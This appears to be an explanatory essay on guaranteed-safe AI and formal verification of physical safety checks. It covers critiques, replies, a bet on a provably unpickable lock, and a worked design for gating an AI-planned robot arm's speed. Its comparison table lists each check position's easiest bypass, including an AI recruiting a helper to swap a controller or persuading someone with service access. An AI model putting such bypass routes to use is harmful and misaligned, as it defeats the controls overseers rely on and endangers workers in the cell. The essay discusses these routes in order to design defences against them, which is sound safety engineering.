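In May 2024 a larger group broadened the proposal in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a verifier to certify that an AI meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. Critics doubt that anyone can make such a model accurate enough.

Andrew Dickson's detailed 2024 critique uses the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal methods to check its Mars landing software. Their guarantee covered errors in the program, but not a defective transistor in the computer or the success of the landing. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no back door. He expects such guarantees to require continual physical inspection. This is a problem for a sealed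 joint, because a thorough inspection may destroy the seal.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he warns of a substantial gap at each step from the property people want to the specification, then to the implementation, and then to reality. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches the world. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

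He also objects to requiring a DNA synthesiser to prove each sequence safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check sequences against a list approved by a biosafety board. That rule is easy to check, but someone still has to stop people from running the machine without the check. Omohundro acknowledges that defending against physical attacks requires models of the device and proofs against a specified class of attacker, which goes beyond current practice.

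### How Omohundro and Ammann reply

Omohundro argues that a proof can show a device is safe without predicting its exact behaviour, by establishing a range that contains every possible behaviour and doesn't overlap the unsafe region. For example, if the resistance of an intact mesh is always between 90 and 110 ohms and that of a cut one is always more than 1,000, an alarm threshold of 500 ohms separates them.

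Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the same case for what she calls a sound overapproximation. Such a model leaves many details open, but everything it implies is true. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature.

It is hard to find bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. If heat and ageing can raise an intact mesh's resistance to 1,200 ohms, no threshold avoids both false alarms and missed cuts. Simple methods of calculating bounds can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If x lies between 0 and 1, ordinary interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Omohundro points out that splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces the error. Ten pieces cut it to a tenth here, but ten pieces for each of six joint angles would mean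 a million cases. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible for the systems under discussion. Useful bounds do seem achievable for a mesh with one measured resistance, at least against a narrow class of attacks.

Omohundro accepts that an adversary may attack the assumptions behind a model. Mechanical engineers have reliable models of steel beams, but those models fail if someone alters the steel during manufacture. He therefore wants formal models to include the ways such assumptions can break. Rowhammer is a real attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip. A proof that assumes perfect memory would not cover this attack, so the model has to include the cells' electrical behaviour.

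That deeper model also has assumptions. Omohundro answers that physicists already know the fundamental laws well enough for everyday conditions, so the process can stop there. Even if he is right, engineers can't calculate a whole joint's behaviour from particle physics, and the laws don't specify how the factory assembled this particular joint.

One of the two further safeguards Ammann offers is a monitor that switches the device to a safer mode if its behaviour departs from the model. A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but goes too far in saying that one would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. However, an intruder may choose an attack that doesn't affect the quantities the monitor measures.

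Her answer to Dickson's question about matching a proof to a machine is cryptographic authentication, which ties the certificate to a particular device. She adds that people must still be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Using this method to support a claim that a device is tamper-proof would therefore be circular, because the signature would depend on the property the vendor set out to prove.

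Ammann also notes that a guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance of failure. That limit may not hold when someone is trying to cause the failure. A sensor that misses 1% of randomly placed intrusions could miss every intrusion by someone who knows its blind spots. Omohundro says ordinary probabilities are enough only for events that the adversary can't influence.

### Proof as one layer

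Some supporters of formal methods prefer to treat a proof as one imperfect layer of protection among several, each covering some of the others' gaps (the "Swiss cheese" model). A commenter on Ammann's post who takes this view concedes that it makes "guaranteed safe" a misnomer.

Recent experience with software supports the layered view. Tegmark reported in a talk that AI given only a written specification could produce verified programs for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expected rapid improvement. AI agents have since proved the correctness of lean-zip, a data-compression program. When someone used Claude to test it with 105 million runs, the tests found two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered (sambowne and Spindler, *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, podcast, April 2026).

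Proof worked there, and the remaining faults were in the parts it didn't cover. An intruder will look in the same places, so a vendor that has proved part of a device secure should concentrate its testing on the rest. That testing will still be necessary if AI makes proofs easier to produce, because AI can prove a theorem about an enclosure that nobody has measured.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

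A mechanical lock is a much simpler test of these ideas than a robot joint. In August 2024 Ben Goldhaber, director of FAR Labs, and Omohundro published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, which proposed designing locks that provably nobody can pick. An ordinary lock can be picked because the parts that read the key also check it, and so give away information about the correct key. Omohundro suggested separating reading from checking, so that the parts a picker can reach reveal nothing.

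Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and predicted that nobody would try to make one or that the attempt would fail. He offered to stake up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, saying that such projects should happen, not that they would. The person who accepted was apparently Goldhaber. Their exchange under the post set these terms:

| Outcome | Result |
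|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no formally verified lock design, its proof doesn't rule out picking, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| The locks exist, and an expert picks one by the end of 2027 | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| The locks exist, and credible experts have tried and failed by the end of 2027 | Goldhaber wins |
| Nobody can tell whether the locks were made, or no credible expert has tried | Each gives half the stake to an agreed charity |

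Hatfield-Dodds also required that the design allow at least a thousand different keys and that lock pickers be able to study it in advance. The team that runs the LessWrong forum would settle disputes.

Defining "pick" was harder. One commenter asked about an electronic key that finds the right shape by feel, and another about a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. With the minimum of a thousand possible keys, someone spending ten seconds on each could try them all in under three hours, and the definition would have to specify whether that counts as picking.

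Goldhaber accepted the conditions and proposed to "lock" the bet in. Hatfield-Dodds asked whether he wanted to stake the full $1,000 or less. The final amount is unclear, but Hatfield-Dodds still called it "my bet" in 2025. Goldhaber later put his probability below 10% because no relevant project had started in six months, but he didn't concede. At ten-to-one odds, the bet breaks even at a probability of about 9%.

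As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no lock that meets the conditions seems to have appeared. If none does, Hatfield-Dodds wins, but mainly because nobody built one, which leaves open whether anyone could. Still, a vendor who claims that a robot joint is provably tamper-proof is claiming something harder to achieve than an unpickable lock, and should have strong evidence.

### Questions to ask

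These questions apply to any product or paper that claims provable tamper-proofing:

1. **What exactly does the proof rule out?** "Nobody can read the key" is a weaker claim than "the motor can't turn without a permit".
2. **Which attacks are in the model?** Ask for the written definition, with its limits on size, speed, temperature and number of attempts. Then ask for the cheapest attack that falls outside it.
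3. **What does the proof assume about manufacture?** The answer should give tolerances, such as the widest allowable gap in a mesh, and name the suppliers that the vendor trusts.
4. **How can a buyer tell that this unit matches the model?** A signature from the device isn't enough if tampering could expose the signing key. Ask what the factory measured on each unit and what an inspector can check without opening it.
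5. **What happens if an assumption fails?** Heat, ageing or a flat battery may take the device outside the model. Ask whether it would detect this and what it would do.
6. **Can an outsider check the proof?** The vendor should supply the axioms, the proof and the name of the program that checked it. A summary in a brochure is not a proof.
7. **Who has tried to break it?** The terms of the lock bet are a good template: independent experts, several identical units and a design they can study beforehand. Ask how long they had, whether they were free to publish, and whether any successful attack was one that the proof should have ruled out.

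## Worked example: choosing a position for a robot arm

This example uses a six-jointed factory arm whose movements an AI plans. Its one safety rule is that the tool must move no faster than 250 millimetres per second while a person is in the cell, the area set aside for the robot. That speed limit comes from a standard. All other numbers below are assumptions, except those with a named source.

### The 250 mm/s limit in ISO 10218

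ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2 of its 2025 edition requires a "reduced speed" safety function that limits speed to 250 mm/s or less, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who works on the ISO robotics committee. By default, the function must reach performance level d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

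OSHA (1987), the American workplace safety agency, cited a 1986 US standard that recommended a maximum speed of 250 mm/s while a programmer teaches an arm its movements. OSHA's later manual, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, keeps that limit for teaching but advises that operators should have no exposure to hazards while a robot runs automatically.

The standard doesn't set 250 mm/s as a general limit near people. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on the forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, an engineer asked whether it did. One person replied that the clause only defines reduced speed, and that a risk assessment can justify a higher speed. Another contributor, who hadn't yet seen the standard's 2025 edition, had run a padded gripper at 650 mm/s after a safety engineer measured the collision forces.

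ISO 10218 has two other ways to limit speed when people are present. Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance for the arm to stop before contact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) sets out the quantities involved. Solving the earlier formula for permits, with an allowance C for sensor error, gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

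Suppose the distance to the person is S = 1.5 metres, the person's speed is v_h = 1.6 metres per second, the arm's deceleration is a = 5 metres per second squared, the reaction time is T = 0.1 seconds, and C = 0.1 metres. The arm may then move at 2 metres per second, eight times the fixed limit.

Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force. Suppose F is the highest acceptable force, k the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the arm and the body part. Setting the energy of the impact, μv²/2, equal to the energy the body part can absorb, F²/(2k), gives

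v_max = F/√(kμ), where μ = m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h).

With F = 140 newtons, k = 25,000 newtons per metre and m_h = 40 kilograms, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at 310 mm/s, and a 40-kilogram arm may move at 200 mm/s. So 250 mm/s can be too fast for a heavy arm. The load also matters. For example, ISO (2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues. A buyer who adopts the fixed rule therefore still needs a risk assessment.

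### Making the rule precise enough to check

ISO's limit covers every accessible moving part, including the elbow, which can also hit someone, but the check doesn't have to examine the whole arm. On a rigid link whose ends have velocities v₀ and v₁, the velocity at a fraction t of the way along is (1 − t)v₀ + t·v₁, so no point on that line moves faster than the faster end. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives a similar reason for monitoring only the tool and the elbow. The corners of a wide gripper lie off the line and need their own check. The same table lists a tolerance of 50 mm/s for the speed monitoring function. If that tolerance lets the true speed rise above the setting, the designer should set the limit to 200 mm/s.

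An arm also can't slow down the instant someone steps in. ABB's *Collaborative Speed Control add-in* (2026) describes a commercial version of almost the same rule. When a laser scanner detects someone in its warning area, the arm slows to 250 mm/s by default. If the arm is still above that speed after 550 milliseconds, the safety controller stops it. Universal Robots (2018) gave about 400 milliseconds as a realistic maximum stopping time for two of its older arms. The example adds these two times and assumes that the arm is either slow or stationary after T = 0.95 seconds.

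The scanner therefore has to notice people before they come within reach. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula from ISO 13855, the standard for such distances:

S = K·T + C

K is 1,600 mm/s for someone walking, and C allows for how far a person can reach in before the sensor reacts. Without C, the distance is 1.52 metres. Universal Robots gave a worst-case stopping time of 1.25 seconds for its older arms, which raises T to 1.8 seconds and the distance, still without C, to 2.88 metres.

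The checker's rule is therefore that if anyone was in the scanner's zone at time t − T, the tool and elbow move at no more than 250 mm/s at time t. The zone extends at least 1.52 metres plus C beyond the arm's reach.

### Comparing the four positions

The table shows how this rule applies at each position, assuming that the drivers accept only signed permits and that a plain 24-volt line enables the power electronics.

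| Position | What the check sees | Time to decide | Parts to trust | Owner's easiest bypass | Technician's easiest bypass | AI's easiest bypass through people | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Planned speeds and the scanner's data | 20 ms or more | Checker, operating system, scanner, firmware, drivers, power electronics, cables | Another computer; programmer, hours to days | Service software; trained user, minutes | A helper connects a laptop; no robotics skill, hours | Gap in the planner's log |
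| Controller firmware | All joint angles and speeds; people only if the scanner connects directly | 1 to 10 ms | Checker, other firmware, scanner, drivers, power electronics, cables | Another controller; robotics experience, days to weeks | Another controller or a service mode; trained user, about an hour | A helper fits a controller; some manual skill, a day or two after delivery | New serial number or changed settings, if anything records them |
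| Motor driver | One joint's angle, speed and current; the permit supplies the limits | Under 0.25 ms per comparison; 20 ms per permit renewal | Permit checker, scanner, keys, driver, power electronics, motor leads | Other drives; drive installer, weeks | Service function, minutes; without one, other drives, days | Persuading someone with service access, days to weeks; otherwise fitting drives, weeks | Opened housings and foreign parts, or only a log entry |
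| Power electronics | Whether the line allows torque | A few ms to remove it | Checker, scanner, separate speed monitor, enabling line, gate circuit, motor leads | Another voltage source; electrician, under an hour | The same; minutes | A helper does the same with guidance; some manual skill, about an hour | Altered wiring, easy to restore |

The table leaves out false premises, which an owner can supply wherever the check is placed. In this example, the owner could make the scanner's zone too small. Crude damage is less useful for bypassing the check. If one of ABB's arms loses contact with the scanner, its speed drops to zero, as it would if a person were standing next to it. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes a similar response to a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit.

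A check in planning software can cover the whole movement, including how the arm will slow down if somebody enters. But it works from planned speeds, and the real arm may move faster if the firmware or a driver malfunctions.

Firmware is the best place to judge speed. The tool's velocity is

v = J(q)·ω,

where ω lists the six joint speeds and J(q) is a matrix that gives each joint's effect on the tool at the current angles. It has three rows and six columns, so the calculation takes 18 multiplications, and the elbow needs fewer. That fits easily into a millisecond. The weak point is still that an ordinary driver obeys any controller.

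The motor driver is the hardest place to bypass, but it can't calculate the tool's speed on its own. A permit solves this by dividing the allowed speed among the joints. If no joint is ever more than 0.8 metres from the tool, the joint speeds may total at most 0.31 radians per second. A permit could allow 0.20 for the base, 0.06 for the shoulder and 0.0125 for each of the other four joints, which keeps the tool at or below 0.248 metres per second. The base can then turn almost four times as fast as it could under an equal split.

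A plain line to the power electronics can enforce the rule only if another device measures the speed and switches the line off, so it is a poor main check but a good last resort.

### The recommended combination

The best choice for this arm is the split design, with the proof checker on a separate safety controller and the limits enforced in the drivers:

1. The scanner connects directly to the safety controller, so the AI can't alter its data.
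2. For each movement, the AI submits a fast version and a slow version. Its proof shows that the slow version obeys the limit and that the arm can change from fast to slow in time from any point.
3. The controller checks the proof and sends the drivers permits that last 50 milliseconds. It permits the fast version only while the scanner's zone is empty.
4. Each driver enforces its joint's share of the speed. If it detects a violation, it brakes, and safe torque off then removes power in hardware.
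5. The drivers sit inside the joints, together with the motor leads, in an enclosure that erases the permit keys and latches the brake when someone breaks in.

Certified drives offer a precedent for the division of labour in steps 3 and 4. According to Schneider Electric's *LXM62FS*, the ordinary controller moves the axis, the drive's safety functions only monitor it, and an incorrect movement triggers the safe state.

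The arm shouldn't return to full speed automatically when the zone empties. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned a sensor's reflector, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the arm struck the worker. Someone should have to press a reset button outside the cell, at a spot where they can see all of it. The service mode should also keep the 250 mm/s limit. A user can raise the limit on a Universal Robots arm in teaching mode, but it returns to 250 mm/s the next time they press the enabling switch, so a temporary change doesn't become permanent.

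A buyer who needs only this rule could do without proofs, because a certified speed monitor and a scanner already enforce it, as in ABB's product. Proofs are worth adding when the buyer wants the AI to choose faster movements that are still safe, such as 2 metres per second with a person 1.5 metres away.

On an existing arm, the proof checker can control the built-in reduced-speed function and the safe torque off input. This is much cheaper and stops unsafe commands from an AI that has no helpers. But a technician can undo it in minutes and an owner in under an hour, so it suits only a company that controls access to the wiring.

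### Five false stops a day

Suppose the arm completes 5,000 cycles a day and the gate wrongly rejects one in 1,000. The expected number of false stops is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 a day, and each one gives people a reason to defeat the check. The chance of a day without any false stops is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so a working year of 250 days would have fewer than two such days on average.

If each stop halts production for five minutes and an hour of production is worth €60, the loss is €25 a day. At the earlier illustrative costs, bypassing a plain 24-volt line for €60 pays for itself in under three days. Bypassing permit-checking drivers with an AI's help costs €7,600 and takes 304 working days to pay for itself. If the arm instead switches to the slow version and loses only ten seconds per rejection, the loss falls to 83 cents a day, and the €7,600 bypass would take about 36 years to pay for itself.

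The slow fallback matters because automatic trips are disruptive. One ABB motor drive, for example, requires a manual reset after an overspeed trip removes the torque. The driver should therefore brake gently as the speed nears the limit and save the trip for a real violation.

Correct slowdowns also reduce production. Suppose a cycle takes 11.5 seconds, including 6 metres of movement at 1.5 metres per second. At the reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the movement takes 24 seconds instead of 4, and the cycle takes 31.5. If people spend an hour a day in the cell, the owner loses about 200 cycles, or 38 minutes of production, which is more than the owner loses to the five false stops.

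Designers can reduce this in two ways, one of which is a better scanner layout. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks where people stand, proposes new zones and compares the cycle times. In its cells, the arm's speed rises from zero at the inner boundary d₀ to full speed at the outer boundary d₁, in proportion to (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀). An owner will prefer small zones, so a second person should approve any change.

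The other is better prediction. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary halts to standard filters that assume people move at constant speed. Its method also uses the person's acceleration. In simulations and tests on a UR10e arm, one version of the method strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other. That figure only compares the two versions, so it can't be used to estimate how many false stops a factory would avoid.

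### What inspection adds

Suppose an inspector visits every T days and notices tampering with probability d each time. If someone tampers at a random moment, the next visit is T/2 days away on average. The number of visits until somebody notices averages 1/d, and each visit after the first adds T days. The expected time to detection is therefore

T/2 + (1/d − 1)T = T(1/d − 1/2).

With T = 90 and d = 0.6, the average delay is 105 days. Even a perfect inspector would take 45 days on average, so frequent visits matter as well as careful ones. Weekly visits at d = 0.6 would reduce the delay to about eight days.

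The formula assumes that each visit gives inspectors an independent chance to notice tampering. If the owner restores the wiring before each announced visit, d is close to zero and inspectors may never find the tampering. Visits should be unannounced, and inspectors should rely partly on records that the owner can't easily change. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes checksums as one way to verify such settings.

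For a fleet, the question is whether a sample finds anything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 arms have been altered and the inspector examines 100 at random. Each altered arm has a 10% chance of being in the sample and a 60% chance of detection if it is, so inspection exposes it with probability 0.06. Treating the 20 arms as independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 71%.

Sampling without replacement changes the result by less than one percentage point. The inspector would have to examine about 232 arms to reach 95%. When an inspection finds any altered arms, it finds on average only about 1.7 of the 20, so one discovery should lead to a check of the whole fleet.

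These delays are far too long to prevent an injury. An unchecked arm moving at 1.5 metres per second can cross the cell and hit someone within a second or two. It completes about 360,000 cycles in 105 days, about 72 of which are working days.

An automatic tamper response can stop a moving arm within 0.71 seconds if the enclosure's sensor takes a reading every 250 milliseconds, the key takes 10 milliseconds to erase, the last permit lasts another 50 and the arm takes 400 to stop. Usually the arm will already be stationary when an intruder tampers with it, and the response will stop it from starting again.

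But only breaking into a joint triggers this response, so the owner could shrink the scanner's zone without triggering it. To catch that, the safety controller can compare the scanner's checksum with the last approved value at every start and withhold permits if they differ. It can also detect whether someone has moved the scanner by checking its measured distances to fixed posts. Inspectors then only need to look for changes that no sensor covers and confirm that the arm in the cell is still the gated one.

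### What would change for a drone or a laboratory machine

Cutting torque is a reasonable last resort for an arm with brakes, but it makes a drone fall. A drone falling from 50 metres hits the ground after 3.2 seconds at 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a related difficulty with walking robots, whose stopping time depends on how they keep their balance.

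A drone's main check belongs in the flight controller, which has the position, speed and map that a rule about airspace needs. A motor driver can't distinguish a turn towards a forbidden zone from a correction for wind. Pairing the drivers with the flight controller still helps, because it makes the controller harder to replace. When permits expire, though, the drivers must keep obeying a verified landing routine instead of stopping. Heavy enclosures are also less suitable for a drone, because the weight of the resin shortens its flight.

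For a DNA synthesiser, the danger is what the machine makes rather than how it moves. The checker needs the whole sequence, but the circuits that open valves and run pumps handle only single steps. The check should therefore sit in the controller, inside the same sealed enclosure as the valve drivers, and the drivers should act only on permits for the approved sequence.

Time is also much less of a problem for a synthesiser, which can wait minutes for a proof. Stopping it may spoil a batch but doesn't hurt anyone. At 20 orders a day, one false rejection per 1,000 orders means one stop every 50 days, so the designer can use a stricter check than on the arm.

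Inspection also becomes more useful, because a product may stay in the building for a day or more before anyone can misuse it. With d = 0.9, a daily comparison of the machine's own count of synthesis runs with the list of approved orders would detect a discrepancy after about 15 hours on average, which could be soon enough to hold a shipment.
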